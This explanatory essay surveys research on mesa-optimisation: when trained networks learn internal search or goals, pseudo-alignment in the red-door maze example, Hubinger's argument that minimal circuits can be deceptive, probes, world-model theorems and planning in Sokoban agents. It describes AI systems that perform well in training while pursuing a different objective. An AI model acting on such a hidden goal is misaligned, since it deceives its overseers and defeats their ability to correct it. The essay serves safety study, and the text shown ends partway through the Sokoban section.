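# Which AI designs produce goal-directed internal optimisers, and how to study them in small systems

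## What a goal-directed internal optimiser is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers choose a way to score the network's outputs, then run a training procedure, usually gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters slightly in whatever direction improves the score. The finished network does the task, but nobody has written down the method it uses. That method could in principle be optimisation, in which the network itself compares alternatives and picks the best one by some internal standard. Programmers write this kind of search into chess programs, but a network that acquired it through training alone would have a goal that no programmer had written.

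Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied most of the vocabulary for this possibility. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent meets the definition, since it searches through parameter settings. The training procedure is the *base optimiser*, and the loss or reward by which it scores the network is the *base objective*. If the trained network also meets the definition, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the objective by which it ranks its own options is its *mesa-objective*. They chose the prefix as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimiser sits one level below the base optimiser, whereas a meta-optimiser sits one level above and tunes it.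 The term describes the algorithm that the network as a whole is running, not a smaller agent inside it.

People write the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever internal standard happened to produce good scores during training. The two need only agree on the situations that training covered, and once training stops, the base objective has no further effect on the network. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who pursue other things and sometimes choose not to have children. They warn that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. Most of their examples involve agents trained by reward, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states more broadly that a mesa-optimiser could arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word.

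### A fact about structure

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show that whether a system is an optimiser depends on what goes on inside it, and cannot be inferred from what it achieves. The cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but its designer did the optimising, and the cap is not an optimiser because it runs no algorithm.

The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan argues against saying that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system were absent or did something random. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water kept in the bottle. One could answer that "rigid object" describes a cap more simply than "optimiser" does, so Filan adds the harder case of his own liver. The liver is complicated, and he could earn nothing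 without it, but it still seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance. He wanted a definition that someone could check from a program's code before running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, still found no established method for attributing goals to AI agents.

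Relying on behaviour would avoid that difficulty, since anyone can observe it, but behaviour during training doesn't show how a network will act on new inputs. Filan put a version of this idea to Hubinger in an interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that gradient descent mostly adjusts a network according to its outputs, so outputs should be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent but replied that a network that searches and a network that applies many rules can give the same answers on every training example and different answers on new ones. Which network training produces depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that score equally well, and that bias concerns how a solution is built. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) draws a similar point from older philosophy: two systems can behave identically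 although only one of them has the capacity in question.

The reply is good, but it relies on claims about internal structure, which are much harder to verify. Hubinger's own example is OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. Anyone watching would have said that they were trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they were closer to a "grab bag of heuristics", with little search and no very coherent internal objective, but watching the games could not settle the question.

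### The maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple example of how a mesa-objective could differ from the base objective. Engineers train an agent to find its way through mazes and reward it for reaching a door. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The doors are red in every training maze, so an agent whose mesa-objective was "reach something red" would earn the same reward as one that aimed for doors.

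Suppose the agent now faces a maze with blue doors and various red objects. It may navigate to the blue door, which they would call robust alignment. It may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects, which they call pseudo-alignment. Or it may get lost. The second outcome is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's competence carries over to the new situation but the intended goal does not. Hubinger often uses a variant with a green arrow, which marks the exit of small mazes during training. The agent then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The larger size tests whether the agent can still solve mazes, and moving the arrow tests whether it is trying to reach the exit or the arrow.

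Going to the red object would not prove that the agent searches, because a fixed rule such as "turn towards the nearest red patch" could produce the same behaviour. An experiment can establish a mismatched goal without establishing an internal search, or the reverse.

### Heuristics, internal fitting and agency

Some tasks need no search at run time. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training does not favour anything more elaborate. A *learned heuristic* is a rule, fixed by training, that maps a situation directly to an output without comparing alternatives. A network may contain many of these, and together they may look clever.

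Other networks do optimise something internally, but the thing they optimise is a description of their own input. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small networks to predict the next element of artificial sequences, each produced by a simple dynamical system that differed from one sequence to the next. Their hypothesis was that the network builds a little model of each sequence as it reads. Write $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ for the observations and $\Phi$ for a matrix that guesses each observation from the one before. The proposed internal objective is then the total squared error on the part of the sequence that the network has already read:

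$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

They proved that a single layer of a simplified network can carry out one step of gradient descent on this quantity if each position holds both the current and the previous observation. They also found that the early layers of trained networks learn to combine neighbouring observations in this way. The gradient descent changes $\Phi$, which exists only in the network's temporary activity, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The resulting improvement within one input is a form of *in-context learning*.

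von Oswald and colleagues call this mechanism a mesa-optimiser, and it does have an internal objective. But the objective measures fit to data already received. A person who reads the prediction may act on it, yet nothing in the fitting procedure gives any weight to what that person will do. Engineers can even install such a procedure deliberately. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, designed a layer that solves a regression of this kind to its optimum at every step, and trained language models of up to a billion parameters with it. Those models contain optimisation by construction and still only predict text.

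An *agentic mesa-optimiser* selects actions by their expected effects on its environment. To do this, the network must internally estimate what would follow from each action, rank the results, and use the ranking to choose what to do. When it evaluates whole sequences of actions this way, it is doing *internal planning*. In the maze, such a network would trace several routes internally, identify which one ends at something red, and follow it. The existing agent TreeQN is designed to do something similar, searching a tree of predicted states before it chooses an action. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary agent trained by reward might learn a similar algorithm if its network were expressive enough. They worry most about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures carry over to the real world, so the safety concern is mainly about the agentic kind.

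### Where the boundaries blur

Abram Demski questions whether search is the right criterion in *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 definition. He separates selection, which tries many options and keeps the best, from control, which steers along the one path it actually takes. He arranges examples on a rough scale. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat corrects deviations from a target. A plant does something similar in a far more complicated way, with no apparent target stored anywhere. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by formula, so it has no goal under the 2019 definition. A chess program searches, so it meets that definition. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program on this scale, and that a powerful controller with no internal search could also be badly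 misaligned, though not through explicit scheming.

Search is also hard to define. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that an image classifier narrows a huge range of possible pictures down to one label, layer by layer, which resembles optimisation if one looks only at how the computation converges. Yet hardly anyone worries about image classifiers. People clearly do search, but they seldom list candidate solutions and score each one. A chess player, for example, looks for threats and rules out every plan that ignores them. A network that searched this way might never represent a complete candidate plan, in which case a researcher looking for one would find nothing.

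Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, hold that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. Their running example is a mouse in a grid with cheese. The same movements fit several possible goals: eating this cheese, eating any cheese, or just not being hungry. If the grid contains no cheese, even random wandering fits the goal of getting cheese, because no other strategy would do better. They argue that looking inside the agent does not remove the problem, because a researcher must still decide which goal an internal state represents, and at what level of detail. This is a serious objection to any attempt to identify an agent's one true goal. It has less force against narrower questions, such as whether a network computes where a move would lead before making it, because the answer does not depend on how precisely the goal is described.

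We should also expect systems that mix search with heuristics. The best chess and Go programs combine an explicit tree search with learned heuristics that suggest moves and judge positions. According to Hubinger, humans act mostly from habit, because searching before every muscle movement would take far too much computation, and occasionally use deliberate planning to revise their habits. A trained network that plans may well be partly heuristic in the same way, in which case it is useful to find out how much of its behaviour depends on planning. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes goals from habits by their ability to combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour flexibly. For example, a stored habit is a poor explanation for an agent that immediately takes a sensible new route when it learns that its familiar one is blocked.

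### Training modes and architectures

The *training mode* is the kind of learning signal the base optimiser uses. Under reward, the agent acts, the environment returns a number, and training makes the choices that led to high totals more likely. A *model-free agent* learns this way without a built-in environment model or planning routine, so any planning researchers find in it must have come from training. Under imitation, engineers record an expert's choices and score the network on how closely it reproduces them. Under prediction, the network sees part of the data and has to predict what comes next, as language models do with text.

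A network could learn chess through reward, by winning and losing games, through imitation of a master's moves, or through prediction of the next symbol in written records of games. Only reward depends on the consequences of the network's moves. In imitation and prediction, the network gets full marks for a blunder if the player in the record made it. Planning could still help a network match the moves of people who plan, so the training mode does not determine what kind of algorithm the network learns. Large language models are usually trained by prediction first, then by imitation and reward.

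The architecture determines how information can move through the network, and therefore how long a chain of reasoning can become. In a feedforward network, information passes once from input to output through a set number of layers. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next and applies the same parameters at each step, so it can continue an earlier computation. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, reads a sequence and uses attention to let each position in it draw on earlier ones. NicholasKees and janus stress that within a transformer information only travels upwards, from layer to layer. This sets a fixed limit on the number of successive steps behind any single prediction. If the network needs a routine several times, such as one for evaluating positions, it has to learn that routine separately in each layer that uses it.

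The cap loosens when a model writes out intermediate reasoning and reads it back, because each written word allows another pass through the layers. *Test-time compute* is the computation a trained network does on a problem before it answers or acts. Some of this computation may therefore appear in readable text, and some in the network's internal activity, which nobody can read directly.

### Probes and interventions

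One of the two main ways researchers examine a model's internal activity is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from that activity. Arghal and colleagues applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, while it moved through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side towards a goal square. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as sequences of planned moves. After the model had reasoned in text, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

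The study also shows what an observer can and cannot infer from behaviour alone. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to the agent's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to the particular layout. But when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. These moves are compatible with the agent having a second goal or merely being distracted. Failure is ambiguous too, since an agent may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it.

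Probes only find correlations. NicholasKees and janus discuss work in which probes read "king safety" from AlphaZero, a chess-playing network. The probe might instead have picked up the number of pieces on the board, which tends to vary with king safety. Even when a probe reads the right information, the network may not use it. An *intervention* tests this by deliberately changing the internal activity and observing the effect. If a researcher overwrites what looks like a plan to turn left with a plan to turn right, and the agent turns right, that is much stronger evidence that the activity guides the behaviour. Interventions are difficult to do cleanly, because making a network treat its king as safe is likely to disturb everything else that bears on the king. A negative result from either method is weak evidence, since the network may hold its plan in a form that nobody looked for.

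Three questions about agentic mesa-optimisers remain open. The first is which combinations of task, training mode and architecture make them likely, given that heuristics or internal fitting might work as well. The second is how to produce a small example whose search and objective are clear enough to test the detection methods on. The third is how planning and the steady pursuit of one goal change as networks grow and receive more training and more test-time compute.

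## Theoretical arguments about tasks, architectures and training modes

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory about which systems would become mesa-optimisers, because they had no clear examples to study. They expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought that producing one sooner would require an artificial set-up. The optimisation needed to find good actions can happen during training, which tunes heuristics in advance, or in the trained network, which searches as it runs. Their central argument concerns when the second option is better.

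### The environment-diversity model

Optimisation power can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits, whatever their source.

Suppose an environment consists of $N$ instances, such as $N$ different mazes, and each instance needs a completely different policy. The base optimiser has $P$ bits to spend in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Let $x$ be the number of bits that the trained network supplies for itself, at run time, on each instance. Let $f(x)$ be the number of bits that the base optimiser must spend to build a network capable of that much search. This leaves $P - f(x)$ bits for tuning heuristics. Since a heuristic tuned to one instance is no use in any other, the base optimiser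 has to divide these bits among all $N$ instances. The network, by contrast, can direct all $x$ bits of its search at whichever instance it is facing. The total for each instance is therefore

$$T(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the amount of search that makes this total largest:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad \text{subject to } f(x) \le P.$$

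As $N$ grows, the contribution from tuning shrinks but the contribution from search does not. If $f$ is a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, setting the derivative of $T$ to zero gives $f'(x^*) = N$. This means it is best to keep adding search ability until one more bit of it would use $N$ bits of training, which is one bit for a single maze and a million bits for a million mazes.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, let $P = 10{,}000$, let $f(0) = 0$, and let $f(x) = 2{,}500 + x^2$ for any $x$ above zero. The 2,500 is the fixed amount needed to get any working search procedure, and the $x^2$ term makes each further bit harder to get than the last. If there is any search, the best amount is then $x = N/2$.

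| Instances ($N$) | Bits per instance, tuning only | Best $x$ with search | Cost of search, $f(x)$ | Tuning left per instance | Bits per instance, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 25 | 3,125 | 137.5 | 162.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 150 | 66.7 | 75 | 8,125 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

Pure tuning clearly beats search with 50 instances, ties with it at 100, and loses to it at 150. The tie stays at 100 instances even if $P$ is much larger, because extra training adds the same $P/N$ bits to both approaches. A bigger budget matters only if the old one was too small to supply the bits that search needs. The model therefore links search to task diversity, and gives no reason to think that longer training on the same tasks would by itself make a network search.

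### Testing the assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that it simplifies a great deal. Its most doubtful assumption is that instances share no useful heuristics. But an exposed king is dangerous in most chess positions, and a single rule solves many mazes. If all the walls connect to the outer boundary, a person who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually get out without comparing routes. A system that learns this rule once in training can use it in every such maze.

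Even modest sharing of heuristics between instances changes the result. If each heuristic in the 150-instance example works in two instances, the tuning bits per instance double, as if there were only 75 instances. Pure tuning then supplies 133.3 bits per instance and the best mixture with search supplies 118.75, so heuristics again do better. The result depends on the number of instances that need their own solution, which may be far smaller than the number that look different. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that $N$ is vague for this reason. One environment might keep the same broad features and randomise all the details, while another might contain two very different families of similar instances, and it isn't obvious which has the larger $N$.

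They also assume that the resources needed to build a searcher do not depend on $N$, reasoning that optimisation is a general procedure that works much the same way everywhere. This is plausible for the basic tree search procedure but less so for the whole searcher, since the network must also learn to predict the results of its actions and judge the situations they lead to. If the instances differ in their rules as well as their layouts, $f$ will grow with $N$ and search will lose some of its advantage.

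The equation also ignores the computation that search uses at run time, although a footnote says that available computation must limit $x$. This limit could be severe, because a brute-force search that tries $2^x$ candidates and keeps the best supplies only $x$ bits. The 75 bits in the last row of the table would require about $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ candidates, so only a search that discards most options without examining them could reach that figure. If the network had only enough computation for 15 bits of search, its total with 150 instances would be 63.5, slightly less than the 66.7 available from tuning alone.

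Chess, Go and shogi are the best support for the model. Hubinger and colleagues argue that tuned heuristics alone do not scale to these games, which is why the best programs also use a hand-written tree search. They thought that an ordinary network trained by reward to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. But these games also show that it is artificial to add the two contributions as if they were independent, because good heuristics guide a search, so tuning makes each unit of search more effective. The model supports the claim that diversity without shared shortcuts favours search, but we can't use it to locate the tipping point for a real network, because nobody knows the shape of $f$.

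### Other features of the task and the network

The table below lists the factors other than diversity that Hubinger and colleagues consider, and whether they expect each to make internal optimisers more or less likely.

| Factor | Effect on search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good play needs a complicated policy | Favours | A short search routine can replace a long list of responses |
| Simplicity bias in training | Favours | It rewards compact policies |
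| A wide range of possible computations | Favours | Training has more algorithms to find |
| A tight limit on network size | Favours, if search still fits | The network must compress what it knows |
| Memory between steps | Favours | The network can store partial results and take longer |
| People in the environment | Favours | Predicting optimisers may require machinery that can optimise |
| No gradual path to a working search | Disfavours | Gradient descent gets stuck before the benefits arrive |
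| Penalties on running time | Disfavours | Ready-made heuristics answer faster |
| Search written in by programmers | Disfavours | Learning another search brings less benefit |
| Narrow tasks | Disfavours | Tuning can cover the few instances that occur |

Compression can favour search even when the training tasks are not diverse. If training uses one long, complicated maze, a network could store every turn, but that list grows with the maze, while a general maze-solving method stays the same size. A base optimiser that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze after training on only one. This benefit depends on the task having structure to compress, which random labels lack.

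The main objection is that gradient descent doesn't favour short programs in this sense. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, contrasts human programming with deep learning. A human programmer usually wants the shortest code that works and doesn't mind if it runs slowly. The extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order and is probably about as short as a sorting program can be. Deep learning instead fixes the amount of computation in advance, and training looks for the best approximate answer within that limit. The essay's example is a network with at most 50 successive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Computation used to compare options can't be used to run better heuristics, so search gains no advantage from having a short description.

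A commenter on the essay replied that training might still favour simple behaviour, because more parameter settings produce it and gradient descent starts from a random setting. The author answered that in a network consisting of one square grid of numbers, almost every random setting is as complicated as the grid itself, so there is hardly any pull towards settings with short descriptions. The main issue was how loosely to describe behaviour, and they did not settle it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the essay's idea of search. He counts any procedure that accepts problems from a broad class and returns solutions, including the way people use analogies and subproblems while examining few complete candidates. The author would call that "not very search-like". This dispute is partly about the word "search", but it matters for the theory because the argument from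 limited computation works best against a search that evaluates huge numbers of options.

The essay also makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. Heuristics offer no shortcut there, so search takes little compute by comparison, and a bias towards simplicity could lead training to favour it. This is very close to the case of large $N$ in the diversity model. The two sides therefore agree about which tasks are most likely to produce search, but disagree about how many realistic tasks resemble them.

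Both sides also agree that evolution is a poor guide here. Evolution changes DNA, which then directs the brain's growth, so everything an animal is born knowing has to fit in its DNA. This bottleneck strongly favours compact brain designs. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly and has no such bottleneck, so the fact that evolution produced creatures that plan is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first seems. A bottleneck could return, however, if engineers trained a system to design other networks.

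### Paths, size and memory

Gradient descent may fail to find a network that searches, even if that network would perform best. Because gradient descent works by small improvements, it needs a path along which performance rises at nearly every step. A search routine has several parts, including ones that generate options, predict their results and compare them. If the first two bring no benefit until the third works, training does not favour building them. The worked example represents this difficulty only crudely, because its model lets the base optimiser supply all at once the 2,500 bits that search initially requires. A gradual path seems possible when the parts are useful separately. A network might first learn to predict the next state because this improves a heuristic, and later reuse the prediction to compare moves.

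Increasing a network's size can make a mesa-optimiser either more or less likely. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including elaborate searches, but it also has room for more heuristics and less need to compress them. A small network must compress, but may have no room for a search routine. Hubinger and colleagues treat both effects as capacity in their paper. In the online version of the chapter, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues separate the two. They call the variety of algorithms that training could find the "algorithmic range", and list the limit on size as a form of simplicity bias. This separation explains why theory makes no clear prediction about size alone. At the extreme, a system that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser, however large it is.

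Memory has a more definite effect, because a recurrent network can carry on a computation over several time steps, which relaxes the limit on running time. A transformer can do something similar by recomputing what it needs from the full text so far, although it may need more layers. The two differ in a simple game where a player must choose a random number, announce a scrambled version that nobody can reverse, and then reveal the original. A recurrent network with a source of randomness can keep the number in memory between the two moves, but a transformer that sees only the public record would have to unscramble its own announcement. Engineers can remove this obstacle by adding the random digits to the transformer's input. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that the transformer architecture is itself biased towards mesa-optimisation, but the process they describe fits a model to the input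 and does not choose actions.

Engineers can also write the search themselves and let the network learn only what to search for. A stronger built-in search leaves less for a learned search to add, so this may reduce unintended search. But it guarantees that the whole system is an optimiser, and its objective may still come from training. To restrict tasks instead, Hubinger and colleagues mention building many specialised AI services in place of one general system. Each service would handle a less diverse set of tasks, but the services might not be able to compete with a general system.

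### Minimal circuits

If search replaces stored answers with extra computation, a penalty on computation should discourage it. Hubinger and colleagues applied this idea to Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can ever be a mesa-optimiser, though they described the conjecture as speculative. The intuition is that a circuit that searches does some of its work on options it then rejects, and a minimal circuit would have no extra gates for this.

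Hubinger himself later argued against relying on a penalty on circuit size, in a post called *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* summarises his argument, which assumes that search is the most efficient way to solve some task. One can then construct another task whose smallest circuit is deceptive, meaning that it performs well in training while pursuing some other objective. If the assumption holds, a penalty on circuit size cannot rule out deception in every case. Vanessa Kosoy gave a second counterexample, in which a circuit steers towards an objective without an internal search.

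The 2022 essay disputes the premise. It argues that search is not computationally optimal for modern tasks and architectures. The essay is about what training usually produces, whereas Hubinger was considering what could happen in the worst case, so both could be right. The essay also notes that gradient descent works with a fixed number of layers and tends to find solutions with small parameters, which is different from looking for minimal circuits. A penalty on running time may therefore make search less common, but relying on it as a safeguard would be unwise.

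### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Kosoy's counterexample raises a problem that time penalties do not address. Demski later applied the distinction from *Selection vs Control* to trained networks. A network doing *mesa-search* compares options internally, while one doing *mesa-control* steers the world towards some outcome without comparing options. His example of a sophisticated controller is a rocket that has an explicit model of its surroundings, with an explicit target in that model, and steers by a formula that is already optimal. The rocket has a goal in the ordinary sense, but it spends no computation on rejected options, so a method that eliminated searchers by limiting their computation would not eliminate it.

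Controllers can also be harder to examine than searchers. A searcher has to score its options, so in principle a researcher can look for the score. *Selection vs Control* points out that a controller need not represent its objective explicitly. If it doesn't, observers can only infer the objective from the controller's behaviour, and several objectives may fit that behaviour equally well.

Some people doubt that the division between search and control means very much. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* asked whether it holds for problems that have exact mathematical solutions. For example, Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the answer directly without trying any wrong ones. As a search becomes more efficient, it examines fewer bad options, and a perfectly efficient search would look just like control,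 so the boundary may fade for very capable systems.

Demski expected controllers to be enough for tasks with simple policies, and search to become more necessary as policies grow more complicated. He was unsure whether the evidence supported this, because OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, did well in complicated games without built-in search. He thought it possible but unlikely that both systems were using their recurrent memory to search internally. An argument against learned search is therefore only partly reassuring, since the same training could still produce a capable controller with the wrong target.

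### Reward and prediction

The argument that reward produces agents is that reward, unlike the other training modes, depends on consequences. If the reward comes only at the end of a long episode, a move that looks bad now may be the right one, so a network that can work out where its moves lead has an advantage over one that can't. The base optimiser can also only adjust the network for a given situation after the network has acted in it. If no stored rule covers a new situation, the network has to work out its response during the episode. Training with reward over long horizons in varied environments therefore favours foresight and increases the amount a network would have to store if it relied on fixed answers.

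But a long horizon does not make planning inevitable. Training by reward can make a move more likely in a certain kind of position because the move has often worked out well there. The network then acts as if it had looked ahead, although it is only repeating what worked during training. The trade-off is the same as in the diversity model. Reward makes planning useful, and the variety of situations determines whether heuristics can serve instead.

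Hubinger and colleagues mention only briefly that training modes other than reward might produce mesa-optimisers. A commenter on the online version thought this a serious omission, because a system trained only to predict could also become a mesa-optimiser if its data were diverse enough, and readers might easily miss this. The list of factors supports the comment, since text covers a huge variety of subjects, predicting it rewards compact general knowledge, and people wrote most of it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives" for choosing one thing over another. Predicting the next line of a mathematical proof, for example, may require finding a step that works, and a network that has learned to find such steps might have learned a fairly general way of solving problems.

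A network trained to predict a chess master's moves may store facts about what the master wants, or may even run something like the master's own search. Any such search belongs to the simulated player, and the network itself does not need to have the goal of winning, since correctly predicting a blunder scores just as well as predicting a good move. A network is an agentic mesa-optimiser only if it selects its outputs for their effects on its environment. Training for accurate prediction does not reward this, as long as the network's predictions do not influence the data on which they are scored.

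One answer from defenders of the first view is that a simulated person might realise it was in a simulation and begin to act on its own account. This would require an extremely detailed simulation and seems the least secure of the arguments. Another answer is that agents are a compact, general way to get things done, so training for better predictions might produce one. This combines two claims. Agent-like structure might improve prediction, in which case developers would lose performance by preventing it. Or it might appear by accident, in which case they could perhaps avoid it with little loss of performance. The argument from human modelling supports the first claim for simulated agents, but neither argument shows that a network predicts better by having its own goals about the world.

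The difference between simulating an agent and being one also shrinks when a network's predictions are carried out. Suppose a program takes the network's prediction of what a skilled engineer would do next, executes it on a real computer, and feeds the result back to the network for the next prediction. The whole loop selects actions by their expected effects, even if the network itself only predicts. Further training by reward then favours whichever simulated behaviour gets results. Training on prediction may therefore produce the ability to plan, and later training by reward may direct that ability towards a more stable goal. Theory makes this reasonable to expect, but it can't show how much of the ability is present before training by reward begins.

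### World-model theorems

Planning requires some way to predict what actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents of a certain kind must have learned one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have applied the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every such combination. A network that represents only the current state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, doesn't have a world model in their sense.

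Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can see the state it is in. The agent receives a goal as part of its input and follows a deterministic policy, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. Goals consist of subgoals to achieve in order, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, and a goal may also offer a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, it must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would, where $\delta$ is its permitted failure rate. Under these conditions, anyone can recover an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each probability from the agent's choices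 alone, and its error stays within this limit:

$$\lvert \hat{p} - p \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and an optimal agent, a depth of 51 determines the probability to within 0.1, while determining it to within 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001. Rare events are harder, and an imperfect agent may never need to learn some of them.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left first, after which the gate must open at most $k$ times in the next $n$ pulls, or step right first, after which the gate must open more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely, so its first step shows which outcome it bets on. The experimenter repeats this with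 different values of $k$. The value at which the agent switches sides is close to the expected number of openings, and dividing it by $n$ gives an estimate of the probability.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They made the agent more competent by training it on longer records of random behaviour, and retrained it ten times to measure the variation. At every stage the agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell with depth at about the theorem's worst-case rate. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect coverage of goals, at least in an environment this small.

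A companion theorem covers myopic agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Agents therefore need a world model only when their goals extend over several steps, which gives formal support to the argument that long horizons matter.

Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it, so their theorem does not establish that such agents plan. The theorem holds for any system that makes the right choices, whatever is inside it. A giant lookup table with the correct first step for every goal would qualify, although it never looks ahead. To find out whether a network uses what it knows to compare plans, researchers have to look inside it, as they have done with model-free agents that play the puzzle game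 Sokoban. The theorem also requires competence across many goals, so it does not directly cover an agent that has only ever pursued one. It is still an improvement on the older good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that any successful controller must model what it controls. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and even a policy that always takes the same action would count as a model under it.

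Two of the assumptions can be removed. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and still do half as well as the best one, and its choices would reveal nothing about the true probabilities. In his worked example, the true probability is 0.35, there are 20 trials and $\delta$ is 0.2. The agent switches its bet at 6, which gives an estimate of 0.30. He also showed that for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that they make the error shrink faster as depth increases.

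Cifuentes extends the result to environments that the agent cannot fully see, and it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. He explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. With no time limit, moving at random will eventually bring the agent back to the lever as often as the bet requires, which makes it an optimal strategy. The agent in his proof must know the probability to choose its first step, but after that it moves at random, so it satisfies a theorem about general, goal-directed agents while doing almost no planning. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its own observations would not need to know the underlying world.

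## Planning in networks trained by reward to solve puzzles

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level impossible to finish, and the player may not notice until many moves later. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so in practice nobody knows a method that solves every level efficiently as levels grow. Researchers therefore often use the game to test planning.

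Most of the experiments below use levels from a collection called Boxoban. It has 900,000 standard training levels, each with four boxes and four targets in a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their agent 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 points for finishing the level. They took away 1 point for removing a box from a target and 0.1 points for every move. These rewards favour planning ahead, because an agent that always goes for the nearest point can make a level impossible to finish. For example, one target might lie at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing a box onto the nearer target earns a point at once, but it blocks the corridor, so the agent can no longer earn the 10 points for finishing.

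### An agent with a memory shaped like the board

Most of this research uses a model-free agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *An investigation of model-free planning*.

The best-studied version has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, with 32 channels of information for every square. Each layer updates every square by the same rule. The rule combines the picture of the level, the output of the layer before it and the layer's own earlier memory, using mainly the values at that square and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore spreads mostly one square at a time, although each layer also receives a rough summary of the whole board.

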